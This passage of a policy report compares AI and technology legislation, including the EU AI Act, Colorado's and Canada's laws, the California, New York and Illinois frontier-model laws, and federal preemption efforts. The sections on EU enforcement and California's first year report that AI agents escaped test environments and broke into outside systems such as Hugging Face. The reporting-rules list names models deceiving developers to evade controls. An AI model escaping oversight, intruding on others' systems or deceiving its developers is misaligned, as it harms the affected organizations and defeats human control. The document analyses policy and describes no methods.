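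The bill lapses on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate revives it. In mid-November, Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) called a revival unlikely and reported that House Democrats were discussing a still broader bill for the next Congress. A list of December priorities relayed in Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) did not mention crypto.

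The extra committee and subjects clearly slowed the CLARITY Act by adding disputes over which firms may compete with banks and whether politicians with their own crypto businesses should write the rules. The GENIUS Act also faced objections over politicians' crypto interests, and its first cloture vote failed 48 to 49 in May 2025. Cloture succeeded less than two weeks later, after the sponsors revised the text. The main difference in the final votes is that 18 Senate Democrats supported the GENIUS Act and none supported the CLARITY Act, which came up seven weeks before a midterm election. Timing may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of breadth.

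In July 2025, some House Republicans held up the stablecoin bill and asked to merge it with the CLARITY Act and a ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve. Leaders kept the bills separate and promised to put the ban in the annual defense authorization, but the final law left it out. It is impossible to know whether a merged bill would have passed. Keeping the bills separate secured the stablecoin law, but it also meant that the provisions more Democrats were willing to support were no longer available to attract votes for the rest, which they might have helped to pass.

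### Self-driving cars and trucks

A bill on self-driving vehicles is incremental. It covers one technology, and an existing agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, already regulates vehicle design. Yet Congress has been trying and failing to pass one since 2017.

In 2017 the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote after a committee approved it 54 to 0. It would have stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles are designed and built, and let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 a year without meeting every safety standard. A similar bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee, but several Democratic senators objected that its safety rules were too weak and that companies could force injured people into arbitration. The sponsors tried and failed to attach it to a spending package at the end of 2018. Although the bill was far narrower than the ADPPA,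 it raised two of the issues that have divided privacy negotiators, state authority and access to the courts.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 has done no better so far. It would set safety standards, displace state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It would be the first federal statute dedicated to autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Debbie Dingell wrote it together, but it passed a House subcommittee by only 12 to 11 on February 10. Dingell had withdrawn as a sponsor and voted against it, partly because of the dispute over preemption, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. The bill was the centerpiece of the 12 vehicle safety bills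 the subcommittee advanced that day, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026).

Opposition in the Senate comes from both parties. In an article that Rep. Kevin Mullin's office (2025) republished, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno objected to driverless vehicles, especially trucks, partly because of the jobs they could eliminate.

Driverless trucks have nonetheless gone further than driverless cars. On May 22, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway bill that includes a federal framework for them. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe its main terms:

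- The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard under which manufacturers must show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human.
- A person would have to be on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children.
- Anyone monitoring or driving a truck remotely would need the proper license, would have to be in the United States, and would be subject to the usual limits on driving hours.

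The highway money explains much of the 62 to 2 vote, since few members want to vote against roads in their own districts. The rules on drivers also gave something to members worried about jobs. The framework would also take less authority from states than the car bill, which would remove powers that states are now using. Federal law already displaces state rules on commercial truck safety, and the framework only confirms that this applies to driverless trucks. The day before the vote, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own vehicle safety bill for the same highway package without any major provisions on self-driving cars.

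The highway bill's size has also slowed it. The senators who wrote it blamed their slow progress on the number of committees involved, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). By late summer the House had not voted on its version, and Congress extended the existing programs to December 11, as Obando (2026) reports in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. No replacement had passed by late November. If Congress passes another extension instead, road funding will continue, but the trucking framework will lapse in January with the rest of the bill.

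## Broad AI laws in practice: the European Union, Colorado and Canada

The European Union, Colorado and Canada have each tried to regulate AI with a single broad statute. The EU enacted its law and then postponed the broadest part of it. Colorado enacted a law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. Canada's bill was still in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

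The EU's rules for the most capable AI models have fared better. They took effect on schedule in August 2025, and officials began enforcing them a year later.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk:

- **Banned practices** include systems that manipulate people in harmful ways or score them unfairly.
- **High-risk systems** are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that they comply before selling the system. Some stand alone, in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Others are parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.
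- **Transparency duties** apply to chatbots and deepfakes. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.
- **Everything else**, such as spam filters, carries almost no duties.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10^23 computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

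The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the US frontier model laws. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, secure them and report serious incidents. They must assess and reduce risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

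The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this chapter, which legislators wrote after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and negotiators agreed on the chapter that December.

The EU could pass a law this broad partly because its procedures make broad bills easier to pass. National governments vote on most laws by qualified majority, which takes 55 percent of the member states representing 65 percent of the population, and the EU has no equivalent of the filibuster.

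The two disputes that stopped the US privacy bills, over preemption and private lawsuits, also mattered less in the EU. The Act mostly prevents member states from adding their own requirements, but the EU avoided a fight over this by acting early, when hardly any of them had AI laws to defend. It avoided the fight over lawsuits by giving injured people no right to sue for damages under the Act. The Commission had put liability for harm caused by AI in a separate proposal, which it abandoned in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

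### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, changed some of the Act's start dates. (Despite its name, it deals mainly with this one law.)

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | August 2026 | Unchanged, except that systems already on sale have until December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
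| High-risk, stand-alone | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk, in products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The main official reason was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into specifications, and regulators would presume that a company following the specifications complied with the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

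Member states were also late to name the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules. The deadline was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it warned that such delays could significantly raise companies' compliance costs.

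The Act's breadth contributed to both delays. Standards for a single set of requirements had to suit both résumé scanners and medical devices, and each country had to find authorities for many fields at once. The high-risk rules also overlapped with existing product laws. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that some of those laws may already protect people as well as the AI Act does. The Omnibus therefore lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where they duplicate rules for products such as toys or lifts, and it ends the Act's direct application to machinery.

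Industry pressure and a change in political mood also played a part. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay four months later. By then it was trying to cut regulation generally. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists ten "omnibus" packages since February 2025, on subjects from agriculture to defense. A narrower AI law might therefore have come under pressure too.

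But the companies had also asked for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left those rules and the bans in place, according to the law firm Steptoe. This suggests that lobbying succeeded mainly where the EU was not ready to apply the rules. For general-purpose models, independent experts had finished a code of practice in July 2025, weeks before the duties began, and providers could follow it to show compliance. The chapter covered a few dozen firms at most, and one central body, the Commission's AI Office, was responsible for enforcement. The high-risk rules, by contrast, needed standards for many industries and authorities in 27 countries.

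The approaching deadline helped the amendment pass quickly. It took effect six days before August 2, 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply. The Omnibus was in effect a must-pass bill, and legislators used it to add a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or nude images of real people without their consent. That ban began to apply on December 2, 2026.

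### Enforcing the rules on the most capable models

The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

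The AI Office moved fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also had an urgent case to investigate, because AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other organizations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). By late November the Commission had asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

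No company has yet faced a fine or a formal investigation under these rules. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January.

Any such case would test the limits of the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The break-ins happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Act covers them, though people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The exemption makes more sense for most of what the Act regulates, because an unfinished lift or hiring tool can do little harm before anyone sells it. An AI agent, however, can attack a company while its developer is still testing it. The frontier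 rules seem to be weaker here because they share a law with ordinary products.

The AI Office's limited resources are another weakness. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the rules fully. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing a company used, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

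### Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state AI law in the United States, although it dealt with only one harm, algorithmic discrimination. It applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they got a job, a home, a loan, insurance or medical care. It did not cover catastrophic risks from frontier models.

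The Act placed duties on the developers of these systems and on "deployers", the organizations that use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's risks and limits. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when the system was in use. Someone who received an unfavorable decision could get an explanation and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

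Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but said he had reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A bill to amend it failed in the spring of 2025. That August, legislators met in a special session and postponed the start to June 30, 2026, without changing the Act's duties.

x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued to block the Act, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily barred its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act. The bill had bipartisan support (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless x.AI's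 lawsuit delays it.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the required impact assessments. It keeps duties of transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Under the 2024 Act, a large landlord that used software to screen tenants would have had to check for signs that the software treated applicants unfairly and take reasonable steps to prevent that. Under the new law, the landlord mostly has to tell applicants about the software, keep records and provide for human review of a rejection. Bias in the software is therefore more likely to be discovered only after applicants have been rejected. Civil rights laws still forbid the discrimination itself.

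Critics had objected to the 2024 Act's broad scope, its cost to businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply, according to Byte Back. The scope added opponents because, while a law on frontier models affects a few AI companies, the Act applied to employers, banks, hospitals and landlords across the state, most of which had never thought of themselves as AI companies.

However, the legislature did not narrow the range of industries much. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law still applies broadly to the use of AI in consequential decisions. Legislators cut the duties but kept most of the coverage, which suggests that the strictness of the rules was a bigger problem than the number of sectors, and that a light duty can apply to every industry without much opposition.

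Outside pressure also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. The EU agreement came only about a week before Polis signed the new bill, so it can have had little effect on the text. The federal efforts had begun earlier, and the court order meant that nobody could enforce the existing Colorado law on its start date. But Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original Colorado Act, well before these pressures arose.

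### Canada's Bill C-27

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the bill combined three proposed statutes. One would have replaced the main part of Canada's private-sector privacy law, which dated from 2000. Another would have created a tribunal for privacy cases. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated AI systems in commercial use.

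An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, calls AIDA's inclusion "a big surprise to many" and reports that the government had held no significant consultation with industry or civil society. AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" systems, but the government left the definition to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the law would cover them. The minister who would have enforced it was also responsible for promoting the industry. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed the kinds of high-impact systems and added rules for general-purpose models, so the committee had to consider a substantially different bill.

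The committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, just after announcing that he would resign. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished bills die. To become law, they must start again and pass three readings in each chamber, according to the law firm Blakes (2025). An election was due that year.

*The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) describes AIDA as an attempt at a comprehensive framework that died in a period of "political turbulence". That turbulence is enough to explain the bill's death. Bills on cybersecurity and online harms died the same day, according to the law firm Fasken (2025), although neither was bundled with AIDA. The cybersecurity bill, C-26, had already passed both chambers and was waiting only for the House to accept a Senate amendment.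 A dispute over government documents had blocked most business in the House since the autumn.

Bundling does help explain why C-27 was still in committee after two and a half years. Canadians had been debating privacy reform for years, but AIDA was new and the government kept changing it, so the better-prepared privacy provisions had to wait. Later events also favor narrower bills. In June 2025, after the election, the government reintroduced the cybersecurity bill as C-8 but did not bring back AIDA with it.

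The problem came more from combining subjects than from covering many industries. The old privacy law already applied across most of the private sector, and an updated version on its own would also have been comprehensive.

### The case for a broad law

Supporters of broad laws can point out that narrow laws follow scandals, so they leave gaps where no scandal has happened, as US law did for years with medical records. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a system that sorts job applicants and one that rates borrowers will have to meet the same basic requirements, even if neither has caused a scandal. The 2024 Colorado law had the same advantage, but it never took effect.

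The EU Act also gives legislators somewhere to put new rules. The ban on AI-made nude images needed only a short addition to an existing list, because the Act already had definitions and penalties. But reopening a broad law for one purpose allows opponents to attack the rest of it. The Omnibus negotiators left the rules on general-purpose models alone, but future negotiators might change them.

Another argument for the broad approach is that it produced binding rules on the most capable models. In late 2023, three of the EU's largest governments preferred self-regulation, and their opposition might have defeated a separate bill on these models. In the wider negotiations, Parliament could offer concessions on other issues. The final talks settled the model rules alongside police use of facial recognition, for which governments won exceptions. That looks like a trade that a broad bill makes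 possible, but it is impossible to know whether the model rules would have passed on their own.

Once enacted, though, the chapter depended little on the rest of the Act. It has its own definitions, enforcer and start date, and it went ahead while the high-risk rules stalled. The main thing it shares with those rules is the exemption for testing, which may prove to be its biggest weakness. A legislature with the votes could pass a similar law separately, as California and New York have done.

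## State laws limited to frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that applies only to developers of frontier models. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's and most of Illinois's will take effect on January 1, 2027. All three let developers decide how much safety is enough and mainly require them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it.

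### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and required outside auditors to check their compliance every year.

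The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. According to a LegiPlex summary, the bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The board would have approved regulations to update the computing threshold and set audit requirements.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI also wanted Congress, rather than the states, to regulate frontier models. Nancy Pelosi, who had blocked the ADPPA to protect California's privacy law, also opposed this California bill. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

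Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

That is an argument that the bill was too narrow. Yet exactly a year later Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold. A size threshold may be easier to defend in a law that requires companies to produce documents than in one that makes them liable. If so, the main obstacle to the earlier bill was the strictness of its duties.

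### What SB 53 dropped and kept

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, cites the report in its findings. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups, sponsored the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the final Senate vote as 29 to 8.

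Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, SB 53. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement, audits and board. It kept the computing threshold, the published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and enforcement by the attorney general. In the law's findings, the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but no section of the law enforces this.

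SB 53 also required little that the leading companies were not already doing. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, and gains some assurance that competitors cannot do less. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

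The two California bills make a useful comparison because they had the same author, legislature, governor and computing threshold. But by the time Newsom signed SB 53, the experts had reported and the US Senate had voted down the moratorium on state AI laws. The comparison therefore supports, but does not prove, the view that he signed SB 53 because its duties were weaker.

### How New York and Illinois followed California

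New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and announced that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York governors often sign bills in exchange for promised amendments.

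The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with one based on California's before the law took effect. Colorado also replaced its general AI law before it took effect. The original New York law covered models that cost more than $100 million to train (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The new version reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and lowers the penalties (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

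Illinois came next, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying, "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. The Act also requires annual independent audits, a requirement California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

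The table compares California's law with the final texts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
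| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to write rules | Only to recognize federal reporting standards | Broad | None stated |
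| Who pays to administer the law | The state | Large developers | Large developers |

### What developers have to do

A developer is covered once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Computing for later modifications, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the total. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three laws the main civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a startup that trained a frontier model and failed to report an incident would break the law without facing those penalties.

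The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

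Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

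The laws make each company's own promises binding, since a large developer that breaks its framework can be fined, but none of them sets a minimum level of safety. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to having outside experts test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and another commits only to "considering appropriate tests". If both skip the tests, only the first has clearly violated its framework.

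When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. For large developers, the report includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. No report is required for a model used only inside the company, but large developers normally send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use every three months.

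Incident reporting covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without authorization, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

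If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

These definitions are narrow. The OpenAI agents that escaped from testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the intrusion seems reportable only if it fits the fourth category. Officials and the company could easily disagree about whether it does.

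California and Illinois also forbid developers to retaliate against employees who warn officials or managers about catastrophic risks. This specific protection covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. In California they can sue, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. Members of the public have no comparable right to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their laws, and only California's attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53.

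### The first year in California

Only California's law has been in force in 2026, and the most specific complaint about compliance concerns xAI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Competitors typically publish much more, but Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match them. New York might have more success, because its law requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and lets officials write rules.

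It is harder to tell how well companies report incidents because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first public summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymized totals.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models it tested were dangerous, used a flawed test environment, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. An incident-reporting law like California's can do little in such a case, because its 15-day reporting period begins when the developer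 discovers the incident.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

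The complaint's caption cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The first allows penalties of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below the $1 million maximum in SB 53. But Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines outside its whistleblower section. Because SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, the state can use general laws where SB 53's remedies are too limited. No court has yet ruled on whether unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance.

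### Limits of the state laws

The fines are small for the companies that could face them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models is many times higher.

Bullock's main concern is that state officials cannot fill in the details of vague requirements. California's emergency services office may write rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. From 2027, another department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, which the legislature would have to enact. Illinois officials have no explicit power to write rules, so the only guidance on audits is the text of the Act. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has few settled standards of this kind.

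Illinois also lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy to deal with, so that the audits become a formality. The Act bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payments that depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses its internal controls, but does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Even on request, the state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

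State agencies also have far less technical expertise and money than federal ones. Bullock doubts that New York's financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could. New York and Illinois have partly addressed the cost by charging large developers fees to run the programs. In California, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Bonta's office was already adding in-house AI expertise in February. The office sued OpenAI about two months after announcing its investigation, which suggests that a well-staffed attorney general can act quickly after a public incident. Routine checks on companies' risk assessments need different skills, which the states have yet to show they have.

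Bullock nonetheless thinks California was right to begin with a light law, and calls the state laws an important foundation. Some of the transparency provisions in the draft Great American AI Act copy SB 53 almost word for word. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would add licensed auditors who also judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. So the state laws may matter most as tested text that Congress can build on, even if Congress then displaces them. A state disclosure law for frontier models can also have much of its effect nationwide, like California's rule on website privacy policies.

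The frontier laws have spread much as state privacy laws did, with each legislature copying most of an earlier text. But the privacy laws apply to thousands of businesses in every industry, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of AI companies that can afford to comply with several similar statutes. Three near-identical laws therefore give those companies little reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for a single standard. The later frontier laws go beyond California's, with shorter reporting deadlines, higher fines and, in Illinois, audits, so developers have more reason to worry about what the next state will add than about the cost of complying with the first three.

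## Federal AI bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. In 2025 House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws without offering federal rules in return, and the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a 269-page draft that combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on some state laws. Seven weeks later they introduced a 74-page bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still in committee in September.

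### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its part of the budget bill. The clause covered state rules that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would still have let states enforce laws that made AI easier to use.

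Privacy Daily (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, said the language came from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and other members of a House task force on AI. Guthrie told the committee that Congress had to write a bipartisan national standard and conceded that it had not yet done so. Obernolte cited support from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI Act. Polis reportedly liked the concept but wanted a shorter period.

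The budget bill could pass the Senate without Democratic votes because it used the reconciliation process. To meet the limits on what such bills may contain, senators recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions. She then rejected the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had blocked the ADPPA, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted to remove it on July 1.

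The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal once it was clear that the clause would lose. Still, the clause should have been easier to pass than any of the privacy bills, since it was part of a must-pass bill and needed only 51 votes. Unlike the privacy bills, however, it offered no federal protection in exchange for limiting state laws, so state officials, children's groups and musicians would all have lost laws or the chance to pass them and received no federal protection in return.

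House leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense authorization that autumn, but dropped the idea in early December.

### The executive order, the White House framework and Blackburn's draft

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

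An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to preempt it. The order therefore also directed the president's advisers to prepare a legislative proposal that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and advised against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The recommendations offered somewhat more than the moratorium, including protections for children and creators, but little on catastrophic risk, the subject of the laws in California and New York.

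In the same month, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office published a 291-page draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its 17 titles include ones on copyright and the use of protected works to train AI, records of where digital content came from, and federal agencies' use of AI. A preemption clause comes near the end. The draft is both an omnibus bill and an attempt at a national AI framework, and some of its subjects are already the focus of long-running disputes. Publishers and AI companies, for example, disagree about whether training a model on copyrighted work is legal.

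Other members of Congress were working on much narrower bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major federal proposals on chatbots alone. By June 2026, neither kind had produced much enacted law.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Bullock reports that Obernolte found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to back a bill. On June 4 they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported its release, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

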